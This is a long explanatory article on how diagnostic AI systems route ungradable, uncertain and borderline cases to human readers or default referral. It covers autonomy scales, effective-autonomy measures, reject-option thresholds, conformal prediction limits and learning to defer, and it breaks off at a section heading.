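# How diagnostic AI systems route ungradable and uncertain cases, and what this does to their autonomy and safety

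## What an indeterminate output is and why its handling affects autonomy

A diagnostic AI system is software that uses patient data, such as a photograph, a scan or a blood measurement, to estimate whether a particular disease is present. Some clinics use these systems to advise a doctor, while others let them issue results that no doctor checks. In either role, a system sometimes fails to produce a usable result, for example because the photograph is too dark, the estimate falls in an uncertain range, or the program crashes. A run that ends this way is an *indeterminate output*, and what happens to the patient next is the *fallback path*.

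Screening for diabetic retinopathy provides an example. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for years before the patient notices any vision loss, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Suppose a nurse at a family doctor's practice photographs a woman's retinas. The software grades her right eye as free of disease, but for her left eye it returns only a message that the image quality is insufficient.

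The practice may take the picture again, which is called *repeat acquisition*. The nurse widens the woman's pupil with drops, and this time the photograph is sharp. The software finds no disease, and she goes home with an *autonomous clearance*, a normal result issued without a human looking at her retina.

Alternatively, the practice can send the blurred picture to a human reader, which is called *deferral*. A trained grader reviews it that evening or the following week, and may see enough of the retina to call it normal or may also find the picture ungradable.

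Under *default referral*, the practice books her with an eye specialist as though the test had been positive, and nobody interprets the photograph. The specialist's examination is the most thorough of the three, but she has to wait for it and may not turn up. She also takes an appointment that a patient with known disease could have had.

The software, the camera and the patient's eye are the same in each scenario, but a person judged her photograph only under deferral, and she went home cleared that day only under repeat acquisition. In a practice with no written rule for indeterminate outputs, the default is that the message stays in her record and nobody acts on it.

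### From an image to a decision

Developers train this kind of software on many thousands of photographs that experts have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The software then gives each new photograph a *score*, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the photograph resembles those labelled as diseased. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to set a *threshold*. The system refers patients who score at or above it and clears the rest.

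Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a *prevalence* of 10%. With the threshold at 0.3, the software refers 90 of the 100 diseased patients and clears 720 of the 900 healthy ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it refers, is 90%, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 80%. A lower threshold would catch more diseased patients but also refer more healthy ones. Every threshold involves this trade-off if the two groups' scores overlap.

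A patient who has just received a normal result will want to know how likely she is to have the disease anyway. The software cleared 730 people, 10 of whom had the disease, so the probability is 1.4%. If prevalence rises to 30% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software clears 590 people, 30 of whom have the disease, and the probability rises to 5.1%. This matters for indeterminate outputs because prevalence may differ between patients whose images fail and the rest. For instance, cataract clouds retinal photographs and is more common in older people, who may also have had diabetes for longer.

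A score has good *calibration* if it can be read as a probability, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. In symbols, P(disease | score = s) = s for every s. Good sensitivity and specificity do not guarantee this. If a developer halved every score and the decision threshold, every decision would stay the same, but the scores would no longer be calibrated. Poor calibration starts to matter when a clinic wants to hold back doubtful cases, because it must use the score itself to decide which cases are doubtful. Calibration also worsens when prevalence changes, so scores fitted in a hospital clinic where disease is common will tend to overstate the risk in a screening programme.

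Systems that hold results back often have two thresholds. They clear patients who score below the lower one and refer those who score at or above the upper one. A score in between is a *borderline score*.

### Why a result is missing

Clinics tend to record all missing results under one heading, such as "no result". This omits the cause, which is useful for working out what would help.

When an input is *ungradable*, the problem is in the photograph, and a retake may fix it. This works if the cause was a blink, a narrow pupil or a smear on the lens, but not if it was a dense cataract. A sensible rule therefore limits the number of retakes, then moves the patient to a care pathway that does not depend on the photograph. An ungradable photograph can also be a sign of bleeding inside the eye, which needs urgent attention.

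In a low-confidence case, the picture is good enough to process, but the system withholds its answer because the answer is unreliable, as it may be when the retina looks unlike any in the training photographs. This is called an *abstention*. A second photograph of the same eye will probably cause the same difficulty. A different kind of information could help, and so could a human reader, provided that human readers do well on the cases that software handles poorly.

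A borderline score differs from a low-confidence output, though the two often get the same treatment. A well-calibrated score of 0.08 on an ordinary photograph may be trustworthy, but an 8% risk is too high to dismiss and too low to justify a specialist's time. The doubt is about the patient's condition rather than the software's reliability. The right response therefore depends on weighing the harm of missed disease against the use of specialist time, and repeating the screening earlier than usual may be as reasonable as having a person read the image. In practice, the two cases can be hard to separate because many systems compute their confidence from the score itself.

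Some patients fall outside the *intended use*, the purpose and patient group for which the manufacturer offers the system. An example is a child at a service that uses software validated on adults. This cause is easy to miss because the software may still return a high-confidence score, so someone has to check eligibility by a separate rule. A retake won't help an ineligible patient, who needs a different test that suits them.

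Finally, a software failure gives no information about the patient or the photograph. Staff can run the same photograph again. If the fault persists, they need the service they would have had without the software. They may need it for everybody at once, because a server outage affects every patient on the morning's list, while a poor photograph affects only one.

### Who takes over

Engineers of automated cars had to decide early what happens when the automation cannot continue, and medicine has borrowed their answer. The standard reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. It separates driving from the *fallback*, the response when a relevant part fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. A system that can drive may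 be unable to perform the fallback.

The relevant difference here is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system does all the driving within its conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after that. A level 4 system also performs the fallback, bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder. Some level 3 cars can do this where a free shoulder exists, but they remain level 3 because they cannot guarantee it everywhere. The short level descriptions in SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy* require a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction at level 3, but require no human driving to mitigate risk at level 4.

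A person can help an automated system without taking over from it. In an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gave the example of a driverless car that gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and signals its operations centre. The car is level 3 if somebody there steers it past with a joystick, but level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre. By the same reasoning, a grader who reads the woman's blurred photograph has taken over the diagnosis, while a technician who tells the nurse by telephone to widen the pupil has not.

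The comparison with cars has limits. A parked car is fairly safe, but a patient without a result is still at risk from any disease she has. Default referral is medicine's closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition, and it works only if appointments are available and patients keep them. A driver has seconds to respond, while a grader can usually take days when the disease progresses as slowly as retinopathy. But the driver is already in the car, and the grader may be in another building with several hundred images to review.

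### Autonomy scales in medicine

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) adapted the levels of driving automation to medical AI. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The levels differ in who monitors events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow a medical domain and population the system serves. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary of the proposal on a Harvard research programme's website, describes it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. At the conditional level, Bitterman and colleagues would make liability depend on whether the software made the error or the clinician did after stepping in as backup.

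*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) uses levels 0 to 4 and illustrates them with software that adjusts drug doses. A human expert watches continuously at level 2 but not at level 3, where the software can instead alert a human backup when its uncertainty is high. Unlike systems at lower levels, a level 3 system must therefore detect when its own output might be inappropriate, because the backup is of little use if the software never calls for help. Level 4 has no backup, and Festor and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present and question whether health care should ever want it. If they are right, level 3 is the highest practical level, and it depends on how the system handles indeterminate outputs. They also place the burden of responsibility at level 3 on the AI, without the division of blame that Bitterman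 and colleagues propose.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data-protection law, describes a similar category of partially automated systems, which make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases. Level numbers are not equivalent across scales, however. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, the dentist at level 3 starts the task, supervises it and can interrupt it, which is much closer to level 2 as Festor and colleagues define it.

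None of these labels includes the share of cases a system sends to a human. One level 3 retinal system might send 3% of its patients to a grader and another might send 40%, and a buyer who knew only the level could not tell them apart.

Part of the difficulty is that a level belongs to a whole system, while patients in the same system meet different treatment. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that AI should act autonomously on some patient cases and support clinicians on the others, according to set criteria. The five-level scale that Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November makes the unit smaller still. They classify a "task-action pair within its deployment workflow", and the levels run as follows:

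- A0, informational support
- A1, advisory decision support
- A2, human-confirmed execution, in which the system prepares an action and a person must authorise it for the case in hand
- A3, bounded delegated action, in which the system may act with no such authorisation at the time
- A4, adaptive autonomous management

In the retinal practice, grading a photograph and issuing a normal report is one pair, and grading a photograph and booking a specialist is another. The normal report is at A3 if it goes out without anyone approving it for that patient, and at A2 if a doctor must confirm it first. A blurred picture sent to a grader with a suggested reading is at A1. One installation can therefore operate at several levels on the same day, and changing the fallback path moves patients between levels without any change to the software.

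This fits the woman's case better than the older scales do, but it is still a proposal in a viewpoint article, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels. They also say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, proposes replacing the single label with four dimensions of autonomy, including how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input.

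### The case for classifying the product

Device regulation largely classifies a product by its intended use, for good reasons. A regulator must decide before the product reaches any clinic, when there is no workflow to inspect. The manufacturer can measure accuracy on a defined population and take responsibility for the result, but not for whether a clinic sends its referral letters. If the class depended on workflow, it would also change whenever a clinic lost its grader.

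Liability supports the same conclusion. Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous systems in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Somebody has to accept that liability from the first day of use, and a category that varied from clinic to clinic would be a poor basis for a contract. American billing codes classify services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by the work the machine does relative to the physician's, according to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. SAE International's driving levels also depend on the role that the design gives each party, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver.

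All this justifies having a product class, but the class does not measure how much a given clinic does without people. A manufacturer can narrow the gap between the class and clinical practice by writing a fallback path into the instructions, for example that patients with insufficient images should see a specialist. The manufacturer cannot control how many patients will take that path, because the number depends on the camera, the nurse and the state of the patients' eyes.

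### Effective autonomy

The missing quantity is *effective autonomy*: the share of all patients presented for testing who receive their result with no human judgement on their case. If N patients come, and the system with its written rules clears C of them and refers R of them in this way, then

effective autonomy for clearance = C / N

effective autonomy for referral = R / N

The two need separate figures because a program that referred every patient would score 100% on their sum without saving anyone any work. Default referrals count in R because they follow a rule and nobody judges the individual case. The specialist's later examination doesn't change this, since it follows every referral and belongs to the next stage of care.

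*When Doctors and AI Interact* argues that autonomy is very hard to define for medical AI because the algorithms depend so heavily on the people who shaped their instructions. This objection applies somewhat to a scale that ranks systems by autonomy, but much less to a count of patients, which depends only on whether a person judged each case.

The easiest mistake in such a count is choosing the wrong denominator. Suppose 1,000 patients come for testing. The nurse cannot photograph 40 of them, the software rejects the images of 160 as ungradable, and another 100 have borderline scores. People handle these 300 cases. The software decides the remaining 700, clearing 520 patients and referring 180.

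| Denominator | Patients | Share settled without human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a software result | 700 | 100% |
| Patients with gradable images | 800 | 87.5% |
| Patients photographed | 960 | 73% |
| Patients presented for testing | 1,000 | 70% (52% cleared, 18% referred) |

Each of the first three rows excludes patients on whom the automation failed or was never tried. A share that excludes ungradable images can also rise while the service gets worse. Suppose the manufacturer tightens the quality check so that it rejects 60 more images, 50 of which would have given borderline scores and 10 of which the software would have settled. The share among gradable images rises from 87.5% to 93% (690 of 740), but staff must now handle 310 patients instead of 300. The shares that include ungradable images both fall, from 73% to 72% among patients photographed and from 70% to 69% among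 patients presented. Only the share among patients presented also includes the 40 patients whom the nurse could not photograph.

The count must therefore start when patients arrive, and include those whom staff turned away as outside the intended use and those who came during an outage. It must also be a count of patients, because counting images or eyes would overstate the software's performance. If a woman has one clear eye and one ungradable eye, the success rate by image is 50%, but she is one patient without a result. She is still one patient after a retake, and she counts as having a result if the second photograph yields one on its own.

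*Coverage*, the share of cases on which the system gives a result, is different from effective autonomy. Software that grades every photograph for a doctor who then reads them all has a coverage of 100% and an effective autonomy of zero. Conversely, default referral adds patients to R even though the software gave no result for them.

A high C / N does not make a service safe either. A practice could raise it by reporting every ungradable patient as normal, but it would then send home every patient among them who had disease. A measure of safety therefore needs to count missed disease over the same N, including patients with disease whom a human reader wrongly cleared or whose referral never led to a diagnosis.

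## Deciding which results the system should withhold

Designers add checks that withhold some results, because without them a system would issue its least reliable results along with its best. Each check moves some patients from the automated route to a fallback path, so the strictness of the checks largely determines how many patients the software can clear.

### Three checks in order

The intended-use check comes first because it needs no image. Staff or software compare the patient's record with the manufacturer's conditions, such as a minimum age, a diagnosis of diabetes and an approved camera. Later checks cannot replace it, because the system may still give an ineligible patient a high-confidence score.

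The system has to check input quality before it computes a disease score, because a score computed from a smeared photograph partly reflects the smear. In pathology, the equivalent step uses a program to find the tissue on a scanned glass slide so that the diagnostic software can ignore the empty glass. Tissue detection fails infrequently, but its failures can affect the diagnosis, according to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on the subject. If the program misses a fragment of tumour, the diagnostic software receives a clean image of the remaining tissue and may be confident in a wrong result. *SCOUT* adds a flag that sends doubtful slides for review, with a statistical limit on how often the flag misses a failure. This limit holds on average for slides from the same sources as the test collection, so a laboratory with a different scanner cannot rely on it.

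Once a patient passes both checks, the software has a score for them, and the confidence check determines whether to act on it.

### The cheapest action for each patient

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose a patient has disease with probability p, and the system receives a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal. The average penalty is then p for clearing the patient and 1 − p for referring her. To minimize it, the system should clear her if p is below c, refer her if p is above 1 − c, and refuse to answer in between. If c exceeds one half, the system should never refuse, because the likelier of the two answers is wrong at most half the time.

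Probability estimates need to be precise only near the rule's two thresholds. With c at 0.2, the system refers anyone with a probability above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the true figure exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

In medicine the two errors rarely cost the same. Let c_miss be the cost of clearing a patient who has disease, c_false-referral the cost of referring one who does not, and c_defer the cost of a human reading. Clearing now costs p × c_miss on average, referring costs (1 − p) × c_false-referral, and deferral costs c_defer. Comparing each of the first two with the third gives the two-threshold rule:

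- clear the patient if p < c_defer / c_miss
- refer the patient if p > 1 − c_defer / c_false-referral
- otherwise withhold the result

Suppose a missed case is 100 times as bad as needing a human reading, and a false referral is 4 times as bad. The system should then withhold its result and send the case to a human when the probability of disease is between a lower threshold of 1/100, or 1%, and an upper threshold of 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

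| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of referring | Cost of a human reading | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 3.98 | 1 | Clear |
| 3% | 3 | 3.88 | 1 | Withhold |
| 20% | 20 | 3.2 | 1 | Withhold |
| 90% | 90 | 0.4 | 1 | Refer |

The patient with a 3% chance of disease almost certainly does not have it, but missing the disease would be harmful enough that even this small risk justifies a second look.

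The thresholds depend on the clinic's circumstances. If graders become scarce and a reading costs 2, the thresholds shift to 2% and 50%, so the software clears patients at up to twice the former risk. Where withheld cases go matters even more. If the clinic has no grader and sends every withheld case to a specialist, withholding costs the same as referring and the middle band has no purpose. The software should then clear a patient whenever 100p is less than 4(1 − p), which means below 3.8%. That limit is 1% in a clinic with a grader, even though the software's scores and the costs of error are the same.

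The analysis above assumes that the human reader resolves every deferred case correctly, so each reading carries a fixed penalty of 1 regardless of the patient's risk. Human readers also miss disease, and rules that account for their errors can give quite different thresholds.

Many services will not want to price a missed cancer against a grader's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that such services can reach the same kind of rule in other ways. Instead of minimising total cost, as above, a designer may fix a maximum error rate and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. For all three goals, the best strategy is to calculate the expected cost of the best available answer for each patient and withhold the answer if that cost exceeds a single cut-off. Only the method of finding the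 cut-off differs. A target error rate still implies an unstated price for human time, and the designer must still decide how much worse a miss is than a false referral.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

Developers usually set a target using a *risk–coverage curve*. To draw it, a developer takes labelled cases not used in training, ranks them by the software's confidence, and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. At each step, the developer plots the error rate among the accepted cases (the *selective risk*) against the share of cases accepted so far (the coverage). If confidence is informative, the error rate rises as coverage grows.

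*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of confidence measures for retinal disease, shows how many results software may have to withhold to reduce its errors. For glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, software that answered 90% of cases was wrong on 14.5% of those when the confidence measure was the probability of the most likely answer. Running the software on several altered copies of each image gave a better measure and cut the error rate to 10.8%. To reach a 5% error rate with that measure, the software could answer only 60.8% of cases, which meant withholding about four results in ten instead of one in ten.

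El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how far software can reduce its errors by rejecting cases. They assumed that the family of rules the software can learn includes a perfect one, and required a guarantee of no errors on accepted cases. With a finite family and enough training data, the software can give that guarantee and still answer most cases by rejecting only those on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. With an infinite family, even one as simple as all straight-line boundaries, there are populations in which the software would have to reject every case. Better results are possible in some other populations, but El-Yaniv and Wiener warn that very low error targets may in general require very high rejection rates.

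Reading a threshold straight off the curve is risky, because the developer will tend to pick a point where the sample happened to contain few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, corrected for this luck as follows:

1. Sort a fresh set of labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases. Then calculate an upper bound, the true error rate at which so few errors would occur only with some small probability, such as one in a thousand.
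3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. If it is above the target, raise the threshold.
4. Repeat, halving the search range each time. Every trial is another chance to be lucky, so divide the small probability by the number of trials.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. When the classifier answered on every image, it was wrong on 6.5% of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered on 96% and was wrong on 4.9% of those.

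But a single error rate is a poor target for a diagnostic service. If 1% of patients have the disease, software that clears everyone withholds no results and has an error rate of 1%, but it misses every case. The service needs separate error limits for the patients it clears and the patients it refers. The guarantee also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the labelled cases.

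### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction*, a popular alternative, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer takes a calibration set of labelled cases and measures how badly the software's output fits the true label in each, for example as one minus the probability it gave to that label. The developer then finds the misfit value that about 90% of the cases do not exceed. For a new patient, the software reports every label whose misfit is no greater than that value. The set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time, provided that the calibration cases and the new patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Statisticians also call this 90% "coverage", but it does not measure the share of patients who receive a result.

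Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the conformal guarantee does not limit errors among patients who receive a single label. This matters if a service clears patients whose set contains only "healthy" and sends those whose set contains both labels to a reader. Software could include the correct label for 90% of patients by giving a correct single label to 80%, a wrong single label to 10% and both labels to the remaining 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both labels to 90% of patients and a wrong single label to the other 10%, which would make every definite answer wrong. A service that wants to limit errors among definite answers needs a method that bounds them directly, such as the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used.

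The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions, it met its overall target, but the sets contained the true label more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for clinically important groups of patients in hospital records. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but that requires enough labelled cases in every group, and dangerous conditions are often rare.

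Finally, exchangeability fails when the images or the mix of disease changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained software to find tumour in tissue images from three clinics and applied it to two others, where the prediction sets fell short of the target coverage. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. They also broke the guarantee by changing only the proportion of images that contained tumour.

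### Errors that look confident

Every method so far ranks cases by some measure of confidence, so none can withhold an error that ranks among the most confident cases. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) shows how many such errors there can be, using scans of 811 patients, 265 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. The researchers set the threshold on separate patients so that the software would keep about 90% of cases and defer the rest, and it kept 735 of the 811. Those included 221 of the cancers, 46 of which the software called benign. A clinic that relied on the confidence check would have sent home 17% of all the women with cancer without anyone looking at their scans.

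The check had some value. Cancers made up 58% of the withheld cases but only 33% of the whole group, so readers would have spent more of their time on women with cancer. In a closely related analysis that kept 731 patients, 67 errors remained, compared with about 85 if the software had withheld cases at random. Nazarov and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a second signal, the disagreement between two images of the same patient.

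Part of the problem may be that the study defined confidence as the score's distance from 0.5, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, as Chow's equal-cost rule does. A score of 0.1 is quite confident by that measure, but if it were a true probability, the two-threshold rule with the costs used earlier would send the woman to a reader. A lower clearance threshold would probably have caught some of the 46, but it would also have made the queue longer.

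A deeper cause is that the software computes its confidence as a single number from its final output. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows that an image can differ from the training images without much changing this number. Shin and Kim propose comparing the software's internal description of an image with what is typical for the class it has chosen. This method matched or beat ordinary confidence in 382 of 385 tests on changed conditions, though the tests used everyday photographs rather than medical images.

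A second program offers limited protection because programs tend to fail on the same cases. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) tested models that combine image and language processing on lung scans. Four of them all missed the same nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with 38.4% if their errors had been independent. No vote among the four could recover those nodules. Abstention did help when the models judged whether a nodule was present, as answering only the half of cases that a reliability measure ranked higher cut the error rate from 40% to 25%. When they judged a nodule's size with visual prompts, selecting cases by the same measure did worse than choosing them at random, so a reliability measure needs to be tested separately for each question.

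Language models that answer medical questions in text must also recognise when they lack information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, removed details needed for the answer, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that the model should abstain on 78% of the altered questions they labelled. When the model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The study included models such as GPT-4.1, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact figures may not hold today. It still shows that a model can answer medical questions accurately and yet be poor at recognising when to abstain, so a buyer has to test abstention separately.

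### Scores that stop meaning what they meant

The two-threshold rule needs probabilities, and many systems do not produce them. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained software to pick out mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. To give it enough examples of cancer, they made a quarter of the images in each training batch show a breast with cancer, whereas the true share in their Canadian screening data was 1.2%. A score of 0.25 from such software, if nothing else distorted it, would therefore mean a risk of about 1.2%. A clearance threshold set at a score of 0.01 because the formula gives 1% would clear hardly anybody. Shafie and colleagues treated the outputs as scores rather than probabilities and found their thresholds by counting cancers in held-out cases.

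The error can also be dangerous. If patients with a score of 0.008 really have a 2% risk, the software will clear them even though the expected harm is twice the cost of a human reading. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are never available in practice, and reports that thresholds chosen from the observed rates of true and false positives have done better on real data.

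Even a carefully chosen threshold can withhold more or fewer cases than intended when the camera or population changes. When Nazarov and colleagues set a threshold using some ultrasound machines and applied it to another, the software kept between 92.5% and 95.9% of patients instead of the intended 90%. Readers would have seen fewer cases than planned, and the system would not have alerted anyone. The machines were all at one institution, so the discrepancy could be larger at another hospital.

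Testing at several hospitals can miss this problem. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) examined ways to detect when software has outlined an organ wrongly on an MRI scan. If a developer pools scans from all hospitals, a detector can score well just by identifying which hospitals have difficult scans. At a single clinic, that detector may be unable to tell wrong outlines from correct ones.

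### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Withholding more of the doubtful cases can make the remaining results less accurate. Suppose the system withholds every case with a confidence below t, and let SA(t) be its accuracy on the rest. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proved that SA(t) never falls as t rises if and only if there are no *inversion zones*. An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is on all the cases above the band.

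The proof is short. Raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂ removes the cases in between. The accuracy before the change, SA(t₁), is a weighted average of the accuracy on the removed cases and the accuracy on the remaining cases, SA(t₂). Accuracy therefore rises if the removed cases were less accurate than the remaining ones, and falls if they were more accurate. Doku calls the conditions straightforward and says the theorem is valuable because it supplies a check. Before deployment, a team can sort held-out cases into confidence bands, measure the accuracy of each, and look for a band that is less accurate than one with lower confidence.

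Doku's medical test used 10,000 hospital stays from the American database MIMIC-IV, with software that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. There were no inversions, and accuracy rose at every step:

| Share of stays the software decided | Accuracy on those stays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35% |
| 23% | 64% |
| 8% | 86% |
| 3% | 93% |
| 0.9% | 99% |

The software was of little use for automation, even though the confidence score passed the check perfectly. At the strictest threshold, it decided about 90 stays and left more than 9,900 to staff.

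Withholding the least confident predictions can increase error, as a study of film ratings shows. Doku trained a model to predict how people would rate films and used the number of earlier ratings as the measure of confidence. For people new to the service, withholding more predictions steadily reduced the error. But when the model learned from early ratings and had to predict later ones, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021, while withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than withholding none. A long record of someone's ratings does not show whether their taste has since changed. Updating the thresholds with recent data did not help, because the model's predictions were still ranked wrongly by confidence. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five versions of the model worked better. Withholding predictions on this basis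 reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small increase as more were withheld.

Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by changed conditions. A clinic that replaces its camera faces the second kind and, if the theory applies there, may need a new confidence measure as well as a new threshold. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mainly from one set of film ratings, and all of Doku's tests used past data. However, checking for inversions takes little effort, and a clinic can repeat the check whenever its equipment or patients change.

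### Too few cases of disease to check the result

Suppose a team has avoided all these problems and wants to show that its software misses almost no disease. It tests the software on n patients with the disease, and the software clears none of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, which is about 3/n when n is large. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect.

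A system that misses none of 100 diseased patients could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, the team needs 300 diseased patients and no misses, and to lower it to 0.1%, it needs 3,000. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, finding that many patients means testing 60,000 and 600,000 women respectively. If the system misses even one cancer, the team needs to test more women to reach the same limit.

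*TRUST* reports a Canadian test of 4,797 cases, of which only 119 were cancers. With so few cancers, even a perfect result would have left an upper limit of about 2.5% on the miss rate. At the stricter of two settings, the best version of the software dismissed about 947 women, or 19.7% of cases. Shafie and colleagues calculated with 99% confidence that at most 0.70% of women dismissed this way have cancer, which is the limit that one missed cancer among the 947 would give. But one miss among 119 cancers is still compatible with a miss rate of about 4%.

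Both limits are correct. The 0.70% is the risk that a woman the software dismissed has cancer, and the 4% is the share of all cancers that the software might miss. The first figure will look small wherever the disease is rare. In a programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, even software that dismissed women at random would meet a 0.70% limit if it were tested on enough cases.

Developers can shorten the wait by adding cancers from other sources. The second data set in *TRUST*, from American and Australian services, had been enriched this way until about 4% of its cases were cancers, and it supplied 389 cancers for testing. This narrows the statistical limit only for cancers like the added ones. If those tumours were larger or easier to see than those in a screening population, the software will miss a larger share of cancers in use than it did in the test.

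## Deferring according to what the human reader can do

A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the person who receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer that usually contains dark pigment. The software is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it passes every suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, passing them on produces more errors and takes up the doctor's time.

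Chow's rule cannot prevent this, because it assigns the same penalty to every human reading. Madras and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty is the right choice only if the reader does equally well on every case. The alternative, which they called *learning to defer*, uses human readers' past decisions to predict, for each new case, whether the software or the reader is more likely to be right.

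### Comparing the reader with the software

If all errors count equally, the best rule is short. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the system should defer when the reader's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the software's. In symbols, with x for the case, Y for the true diagnosis and M for the reader's answer, it should defer if

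P(M = Y | x) ≥ the largest P(Y = y | x) over the possible diagnoses y.

A human reading also takes time. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a cost c for each deferral, so the reader has to be better by at least c. Suppose a service would accept one extra error to save 20 readings, which makes c 5 percentage points, and three patients arrive:

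| Patient | Software's chance of being right | Reader's chance | Reader's advantage | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 99% | 2 points | Keep the software's answer |
| B | 70% | 90% | 20 points | Defer |
| C | 70% | 60% | −10 points | Keep the software's answer |

A confidence check would treat B and C alike because the software is equally unsure about both. The rule only picks the better of two options, and the software will still be wrong on cases like C three times in ten. A service that also offers a specialist's examination should include that in the comparison.

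The reader's skill matters even more when errors have unequal costs. With costs of 100 for a missed case, 4 for a false referral and 1 for a human reading, the earlier two-threshold rule withheld results between 1% and 75% risk, but it assumed a perfect reader. Suppose the reader detects 90% of disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, whatever the software's score. For a patient with risk p, the expected cost of deferral is then 1 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.1 × 4(1 − p), or 1.4 + 9.6p. Deferral has a lower expected cost than either clearing or referring the patient only when her risk is between 1.5% and 19%. A patient with a 20% risk, who would go to a reader under the earlier rule, should go straight to the specialist, because the reader might wrongly send her home. If the reader detects only 40% of disease, the range shrinks to between 3.5% and 4.1%, so human reading is rarely worthwhile.

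### Training the software and the deferral rule together

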